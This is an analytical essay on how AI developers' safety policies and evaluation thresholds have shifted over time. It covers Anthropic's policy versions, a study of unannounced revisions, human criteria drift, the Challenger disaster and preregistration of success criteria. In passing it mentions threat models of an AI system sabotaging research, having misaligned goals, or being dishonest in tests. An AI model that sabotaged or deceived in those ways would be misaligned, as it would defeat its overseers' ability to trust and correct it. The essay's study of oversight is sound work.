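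SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, criticised the new version for replacing precise definitions with descriptions. It argued that Anthropic had given itself room to change its criteria as models improved and was asking the public to trust its judgement. One of SaferAI's examples was the change from the 50% test to the entry-level researcher standard.

SaferAI is right that the new threshold is harder to check. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model has automated a junior researcher's job if it does everything except notice when an experiment has gone wrong. But SaferAI's example compares two different abilities, surviving without human help and doing AI research. The old figure also depended on tasks that Anthropic had never settled.

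Anthropic explains its reasons in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had come to believe that the autonomous abilities it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It also thought that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, its staff would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

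That last change puts the burden of proof on the company, which is stricter in principle than a threshold that a model can fall short of. The change to the autonomy threshold made release easier. Anthropic had been testing models against the old threshold for a year, so this was metric drift, though the reason for it may well be correct.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that could replace an entry-level researcher would require ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would require at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model.

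Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It explained that thresholds do not naturally come in levels and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

### The security standard in May 2025

Shortly before that activation, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The standard covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

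Until May 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it narrowed this promise to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The new standard still listed "internal employees" among the threats it covered, but a footnote excluded anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time.

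Anthropic argued that its bioweapons threshold was mainly about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a widely shared way around the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. For the research threshold, the main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which protection against theft does little to prevent.

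This may be a fair estimate of the risk. But employees with access are the people best placed to leak the weights, and a single leak could give everyone the model without filters. The argument is also harder to accept because Anthropic excluded these insiders in the same month that it had to meet the standard, when it must have known what its security could handle.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that changed both the threshold and the safeguards. The new version dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, and the one remaining research threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which was how Anthropic had already been interpreting "dramatic acceleration".

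Anthropic also divided its safeguards into those it would put in place whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It moved security against states to the second group. It replaced its general commitment to pause with a promise to delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched.

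Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its top security level as "currently not possible".

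The third reason rests on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive on a closer look. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely grades itself. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally.

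They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because the policy had long contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding.

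The collective action argument justifies some of the changes. A company should not promise to meet a requirement alone if it could only do so with a national government's help. But the argument does not explain why Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold. That threshold required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misaligned goals, which it could have produced regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis, but Anthropic no longer promises to write the case.

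### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the research threshold twice more within five months. In April it described its changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. In July it adopted the current version, which a model can reach in either of two ways.

Anthropic's first criterion is that AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, so that two years of progress happen in one. If AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year, from more computing power and better algorithms combined, Anthropic would look for about an 81-fold improvement.

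The July version also addressed a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as reached, because the overall trend might continue as before. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define. But it also excludes a case that some people would have counted.

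| Version | Ability that counts | What reaching it requires |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50% success on tests of autonomy | ASL-3 safeguards, and a pause if they are not ready |
| October 2024 | Automates an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerates AI progress | Stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | ASL-3 security and a written case for the first; at least ASL-4 security for the second |
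| February 2026 | Could fit two years of AI progress into one | Company safety projects and public risk reports; stronger measures are recommendations |
| July 2026 | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | As in February 2026 |

Over three years, the ability that triggers a response moved from doing half of a set of short tasks to replacing a whole research department, while the promised response became weaker. Anthropic gave public reasons for most of the steps, and some of those reasons are good. We can't tell from the table whether today's models would be safer under the 2023 policy, because nobody knows how Anthropic would have acted when the old commitment to pause became expensive.

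### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have made similar changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety policies from seven companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 test version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI announced this change in its changelog. The rule uses the same collective action argument that Anthropic made central to version 3.0 of its own policy ten months later.

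OpenAI's changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lists twelve items but omits at least two changes. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to continue to "enable external research and government access" when it released models, and version 2 kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. The changelog also omits a new footnote, under which models derived from one below the "High" danger threshold, for instance by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

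Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research in September 2025. Under the old wording, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. Under the new wording, it must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially compared with "historical rates".

This definition became vaguer because DeepMind removed both the number and the baseline years, although its announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". Removing "can" may matter more, because a model that could double the pace of research but had not yet been used to do so would have reached the old threshold and not the new one. DeepMind could fairly reply that "2x" was only an example, but the baseline years were part of the rule. Anthropic kept both a factor of two and a range of years when it rewrote its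 policy a few months later.

### 710 commitments in twelve revisions

These examples could be unrepresentative, since critics tend to pick out the worst changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore traced all 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

For each commitment in an old version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. New commitments counted as additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who has to act, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Changing "must" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

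Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, disclosed each material change. The account could announce the change and its direction, announce it partially, or leave it out. In a typical partial announcement, Microsoft wrote "Adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog without stating that it had gone from reviewing its policy every six months to at least every twelve.

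If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number left out, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI's revision had 42 material changes, of which the company announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57% (24/42) on the strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 24% (10/42) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

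| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, test version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
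| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 22 | No account | No account |

In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies left out 30% of material changes altogether (the lenient rate). For about another third, they named only the general area, so readers had to find the change themselves. Counting both groups gives the strict rate of 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%.

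xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so it has no rate and does not affect the 64%. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. One of those changes replaced a numerical limit on how often its models may be dishonest in a test with a general description of acceptable risk.

Anthropic has a mixed record of disclosing its changes. It is the only company that has published marked-up copies showing every edit, which it did for five revisions, including the one that excluded more insiders. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu found that Anthropic's long explanation of that version omitted changes such as the removal of a commitment to keep a list of other abilities, including cyberattacks, that might need stronger safeguards.

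Longer accounts were not clearly better. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

A company can also change a policy without announcing a new version. In March 2025, Meta replaced its policy with an edited file under the same version number. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", which limited the policy to models that exceed them.

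### Whether the changes weaken the policies

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

This figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage alone is enough to judge whether a policy became weaker overall, because a promise to publish a report every few months counts as much as a promise to pause training. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the first figure falls to 70%.

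Companies were more open about strengthenings than weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an account, all but Anthropic's first. If direction made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. However, some revisions had very few strengthenings, and OpenAI's had only two.

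Under the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but they more often announced weakenings in vague terms. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have built.

### How reliable the coding is

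Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, produced the first set of codes. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 turned up one error. Three more runs of the same model gave different codes for some commitments, so Zhu re-examined 249 commitments and had a fresh instance of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers.

No person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently. Zhu also designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements, so the checks mostly show that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that another expert would have written the same rules.

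The hardest judgement was whether a company had announced a change fully or partially. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty, and their agreement with Zhu on this judgement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They agreed with Zhu much more often, in 94% of cases, on whether the company had left the change out altogether. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

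The lenient rate is less stable than that agreement suggests. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed commitments and 30% afterwards, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting: it is 49% if each section of a policy is counted once, and treated as announced when the company announced any change in it.

Classifying these changes depends heavily on judgement. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu classed as a silent weakening. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the 2025 versions still included a pause in training under some conditions. Someone else might reasonably have called this a partial change.

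The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but under each of these checks of the strict rate, a company's own account still leaves out or blurs around half or more of the material changes. There is no similar study of other industries' safety rules, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusual.

### What the law requires

Zhu explains that two sets of rules now cover revisions. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a material modification to its safety policy must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification".

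Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess their safety policy at least every twelve months. When they update the policy, they must write a changelog that explains how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither requires a company to list every commitment it changed. A developer could loosen ten commitments, explain that it had made its safeguards "more flexible" to keep up with new research, and probably comply with both. Without a justification, it is hard to judge whether a change was sensible, but a justification doesn't help anyone find the changes that the company chose not to discuss.

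There is no sign so far that the California law has made companies' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference.

Companies can also weaken a voluntary policy to match a legal minimum. When Microsoft changed its policy reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, it said it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU code allows at most twelve months between reviews, so Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule and still complied.

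## Why standards shift without intent, and when a change is justified

People change their standards even when they have little to gain, and often without noticing. So although AI companies have commercial reasons to loosen their own rules, a company that moves a standard may not be doing it on purpose.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nine people who build products on language models evaluated a model's output. The model's task was to list the people, companies and other named entities in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, such as requiring every entity to be a proper noun, and gave individual outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

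Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers call the result "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of error they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

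The researchers had supplied the task, so these participants had little reason to flatter the model by changing "all" to "most." The same change would look suspicious in a company's announcement.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all their criteria before judging any outputs. That would justify defining a goal late, as OpenAI did with its research intern, but a study of nine people in sessions of about an hour is not enough to establish it. One participant thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first, which might have prevented some of the drift.

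*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern in a later study and raises the question of whether people are discovering what they really want or fitting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. If they are fitting their criteria to those outputs, the new criteria will be no better than the old ones for judging the next model.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether people's standards stay the same when the thing they are judging doesn't change. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by people. Typically about three weeks later, they rated another set of AI ideas along with the same human one, without being told beforehand that an idea would be repeated.

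The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance, and the paper's title is stronger than its evidence for a general drift. There is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points for us to be confident that her opinion had changed.

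Even a small shift in raters' standards can look like progress. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings, and its new selection of ideas scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged human idea had gained more than that, and correcting for this turned the improvement into a loss of 0.16. The interval around that figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped. If they had not repeated the human idea, they could easily have reported a gain that came from the raters.

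### When failures become rare

People's standards can also shift because a problem is getting better. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For about half of the 21 students analysed, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the rest, the share of these dots fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue, while the other group's answers hardly changed.

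The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. It also appeared in more complex judgements. In one experiment, people played members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. When the share of blue dots instead rose from 6% to 50%, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

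Suppose an engineer watches recordings of a delivery robot and marks the unsafe moments. As the robot improves and these become rare, she might start marking slightly clumsy turns that she would have ignored a year earlier. Her count would then fall more slowly than the danger did, and the robot would seem to have stopped improving.

However, the effect depends on what people learn about their mistakes. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports an online repeat of the dot task, with 51 people in the main analysis. Without feedback, people called more dots blue when blue became rare, as in the earlier study. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become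 more cautious about calling a dot blue.

Later results are mixed. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, the widening effect without feedback was weak and not statistically significant. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats psychology studies, failed to reproduce a related finding about how people judge body size. The original researchers accepted the result but thought their design had included too few ambiguous cases. The replication also tested fewer people, 201 compared with 419.

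These experiments are only an analogy for engineering teams, because the participants judged alone and mostly by eye, whereas a team can write its definitions down and argue about them. The analogy is closest when one person classifies many ambiguous events and never finds out whether she was right, for instance when she decides whether a safety driver needed to take over.

The kind of feedback may also matter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. A manager who circulates only the missed hazards, or only the false alarms, could plausibly shift a team's standard without changing the written rule.

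### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how standards shifted at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

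Vaughan had expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but the archives showed that NASA had a clear process for such decisions and had consistently followed it. She called what she saw the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal.

In the shuttle's original design, hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that it had partly burned one. Engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and later flights returned safely. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Thiokol responded to further damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable".

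Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the damage didn't alarm the engineers more. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage happened in circumstances so unusual that the engineers did not expect them to recur. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

The standard moved because people compared each flight with earlier flights rather than with the original design. The campus robot's owners could make the same mistake. If they accept any monthly success rate that is at most 2 percentage points below the previous month's, the rate can fall from 90% to 80% in five months without failing the test.

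In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, gives an example of this reasoning. Officials noted that the gas had burned through only a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so the officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

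Not everyone's standards had shifted. In 1979, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in a memo. In December 1982, Marshall made the joint's safety classification stricter because tests had shown that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup. But management never grounded the shuttle to fix the joint, so the stricter classification did little to protect the crew.

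The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed and found that the people who made it did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. Vaughan puts more weight on the organisation. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Her account seems to explain the years of gradual acceptance better than the final hours, when engineers did object and managers overruled them.

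Vaughan's work applies to engineering teams much more directly than the dot experiments do, since NASA's reviews were decisions about whether a machine was ready. NASA repeated the pattern before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, as its staff grew used to foam striking the vehicle during launch. But these are two accidents at one agency, and nobody investigates the many organisations that accept unexpected damage and never have a disaster. We therefore can't estimate from these cases how often this kind of drift leads to disaster.

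### The AI effect

NASA's standard became more lenient, but standards for AI often become stricter after a machine meets them. People stop counting an ability as intelligence once a computer has it, which is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this in 2004 as a recurring pattern in AI research, and chess and speech recognition are common examples.

Defenders of AI have a fair complaint about shifting standards. If a critic argues that computers aren't intelligent because they play chess badly, then switches to another task when they play it well, no result could change her mind.

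But a pass can also show that the test measured the wrong thing. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. Anyone who had agreed with Hofstadter then had to conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that chess doesn't require general intelligence. The second conclusion was clearly better, even though it meant dropping the test.

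A critic who drops a test should also give up any conclusions she drew from machines' failure to pass it. For example, if she decides that beating a chess champion is poor evidence of intelligence, she should no longer treat machines' earlier losses as good evidence that they lacked it. A critic can reasonably hold that passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, but she is more convincing if she took that position before a machine passed. That position is hard to defend for chess, since most intelligent people would lose to a champion.

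### Two disputed passes of the Turing test

People have had this argument about the Turing test at least twice. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

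Turing forecast that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time, and others later treated that figure as a pass mark. He had suggested judging the machine by comparing how often it fooled interrogators with how often a man fooled them by pretending to be a woman in the same game.

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human, which exceeded the organisers' threshold of 30%. Critics objected that the character gave the program an excuse for bad English and gaps in its knowledge. They also objected, correctly, that 30% was not Turing's pass mark. But the organisers had used the same figure in a 2008 contest, when the best program reached 25%, so they had not lowered the threshold for Goostman.

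In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a more careful test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will mistake the program for the person half the time, so 50% is the natural pass mark.

| Program | How often interrogators took it for the person | Above the borrowed 30%? | Above 50%? |
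|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a human character | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a human character | 56% | Yes | Yes, but not significantly |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% | No | No |

GPT-4.5 passed by either standard when it played a character. Critics replied that the test measures imitation rather than intelligence, and the results partly support them. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far simpler program. Jones and Bergen also doubled GPT-4.5's score by telling it to play a character, which improved its imitation without making it more intelligent.

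Whether these critics changed their standard depends on what they thought before. Philosophers such as John Searle were arguing by 1980 that a program could pass for a person without understanding anything, and a critic who agreed then has no reason to change her mind now. But a critic who treated the test as decisive until a machine passed it has changed her standard and should explain why.

### Replacing benchmarks

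AI researchers also replace their own tests, often for good reasons. A benchmark can't distinguish between the best models when they all score close to the maximum, and some benchmarks contain wrong answers or impossible tasks. But a new benchmark changes what a score means.

In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check problems from SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix real bugs. They found that many problems had vague descriptions or tests that could reject correct solutions, and OpenAI released 500 of the better problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original and 33% on the new version. The change was sensible, although it also made OpenAI's model look better. Because OpenAI published both scores, readers could see that the model had not improved.

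The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, by keeping only questions that leading models had answered wrongly. This makes a test hard, but it can also fill it with questions that have wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer key. If models get 80% of the other 950 right, 190 of those will survive the filter, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers will catch some, but probably not all. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions.

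The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Correcting answer keys was a good reason to revise the exam, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with older scores on the original. Removing faulty questions tends to raise scores, while removing easy ones lowers them. Measuring the effect of the revision requires testing the same model on both versions.

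### Four tests for a justified change

Since both lenient and strict changes can be right, the direction of a change is not enough to judge it by. Four questions are more useful:

- **Would people have accepted the reason before they knew the result?** A university that says in March that it doesn't need deliveries in the rain is more believable than one that says so after the robot has failed in the rain.
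- **Does the new rule apply equally to rivals and to earlier systems?** If a 35-minute delivery now counts as a success, it should also count for the human couriers and for last year's robot.
- **Does the change sometimes hurt whoever proposed it?** A developer that corrects a benchmark's answer key should also remove points its own model gained from wrong answers.
- **Does whoever made the change still report the old score?** If so, people who disagree with the change can ignore it.

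A justified change can fail one of these tests. For example, a company might find a real evaluation error that affects only its own product. But a change that fails most of these tests needs much stronger evidence.

NASA, for example, loosened its rule for certifying turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. According to Feynman, NASA seems to have started with the Federal Aviation Administration's practice, which required two sample engines each to run without failure for twice as long as the period being certified. A cracked blade counted as a failure. When cracks appeared in many blades, NASA began to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them and replace the blades between flights.

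The reason for the change was partly acceptable in advance, because the FAA was considering a similar allowance for slow cracks. But that allowance would require thoroughly tested materials and careful analysis with known models, and Feynman found that the shuttle engine met none of these conditions. The change also fails the test of equal treatment, since an aircraft engine with the same cracks would still have failed under the FAA's rule. It made certification easier for the agency that proposed it, and officials claimed they had not abandoned the original criteria.

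Feynman concedes that NASA's argument about the blades "may in fact be true". Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades broke. But this was too little evidence to show that a crack would never become a fracture during a mission.

Brooks tightened his criterion when he declined to count Waymo's San Francisco service, which relies on remote staff, as the driverless taxi service he had expected no earlier than 2032. His reason is credible even though he didn't write it down in 2018, because many people then would probably have agreed that a self-driving car shouldn't need human help. He can also apply the condition equally to Waymo, Tesla and the defunct Cruise. But there is good reason to be suspicious of the change, because he predicted only that the service would not arrive before a certain date, and any extra requirement makes him more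 likely to be right. He has left the 2018 wording in place, though, so a reader who thinks remote help shouldn't matter can mark the prediction wrong.

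## Fixing success criteria before the results are known

Brooks could have avoided the dispute over remote help by saying in 2018 whether his predictions allowed it. Preregistration can prevent such disputes. Before a test begins, the people running it write down the full readiness criterion and how they will analyse the results, date the document and store it where nobody can edit it unnoticed.

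### What to write down

The claim comes first because every other entry depends on it. It should be specific enough to test, such as "Version 4.2 can fill orders in aisles 1 to 40 at night with no attendants" rather than "Our robot is ready for warehouse work." Naming the version stops the company from switching to better software during the test.

The team then sets a rule for choosing the test tasks or roads, though it doesn't have to list them. If an outsider draws the robot's orders at random after the software is frozen, the engineers know the rule but can't tune the robot for particular orders.

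Writing the lists of permitted help and of failures takes the most imagination. It helps to suppose that the robot has just failed and ask what excuses the company would make. The team should add the reasonable ones, such as a fire alarm in the building, to the list of exclusions and explicitly rule out the others.

The threshold and comparator have to fit the claim, and the team has to decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. "As good as our staff" could mean that the robot scores at least as high, or that any gap is too small to matter. A stopping rule fixes when the test ends, because a team that can stop after any good night will pass more often than it should. The team also writes down which results would count as failing and what the company will do then, because otherwise a near miss can easily be called "promising".

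In Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift, people discovered some of their criteria only by grading outputs. A team can allow for this by running a small pilot, revising its criteria as often as it likes, and registering them before testing the system on a fresh set of tasks. It can still amend the registration later if it leaves the old wording visible and gives the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen results.

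### A registration for a warehouse robot

Here is a complete registration for an invented robot that takes goods from shelves and puts them in crates.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Registered on 10 February in a public registry. The test starts on 1 March and should take two weeks. |
| Claim | Version 4.2 of the software can fill single-product orders in aisles 1 to 40 on the night shift, with no attendants in the aisles. |
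| Decision | If the robot passes, the warehouse will move its two night attendants to other work. |
| Sample | 2,000 orders for the robot and 2,000 for the night shift's human pickers. The company freezes the software on 28 February. Each evening from 1 March, the warehouse's auditor draws both sets at random from that night's orders for items under 5 kg, including glass. |
| Permitted help | A remote worker may confirm which item is the right one in up to 40 orders. Any further confirmation, or any other help, makes the order a failure. |
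| Failures | A wrong item or quantity, a damaged item, or an item that takes more than ten minutes to reach its crate. If the robot hits a person, the test ends and the robot fails. |
| Comparator | The pickers' success rate on the same nights. The people who check the crates don't know who filled them. |
| Threshold | The robot passes if the 95% confidence interval for its success rate minus the pickers' (normal approximation) lies entirely above −1.5 percentage points. |
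| Exclusions | Orders that customers cancel before work starts, and orders during a fire alarm. The auditor replaces them and reports how many there were. Network faults and flat batteries don't count as exclusions. |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after 2,000 orders each. Nobody calculates a success rate before then. Version 4.2 gets one attempt. |
| What counts as failing | Any result that doesn't meet the threshold, including one that is too uncertain to decide. The attendants stay, and the company will not describe version 4.2 as able to work unattended. |
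| Publication | The auditor publishes the result by 31 March, whatever it is. |
| Amendments | Each gets a number, a date, a reason and a statement of who had seen which results. The original text stays visible. If anyone had seen results, the auditor reports the outcome under both rules and the original rule decides. |

If the pickers fill 1,970 of their 2,000 orders correctly, the robot needs 1,957 to pass. It would then be 0.65 points behind, with an interval from −1.48 to 0.18. With 1,956, the lower end falls to −1.53 and the robot fails. Failing by one order is harsh, but any threshold produces cases like this, and the company agreed to this one in February.

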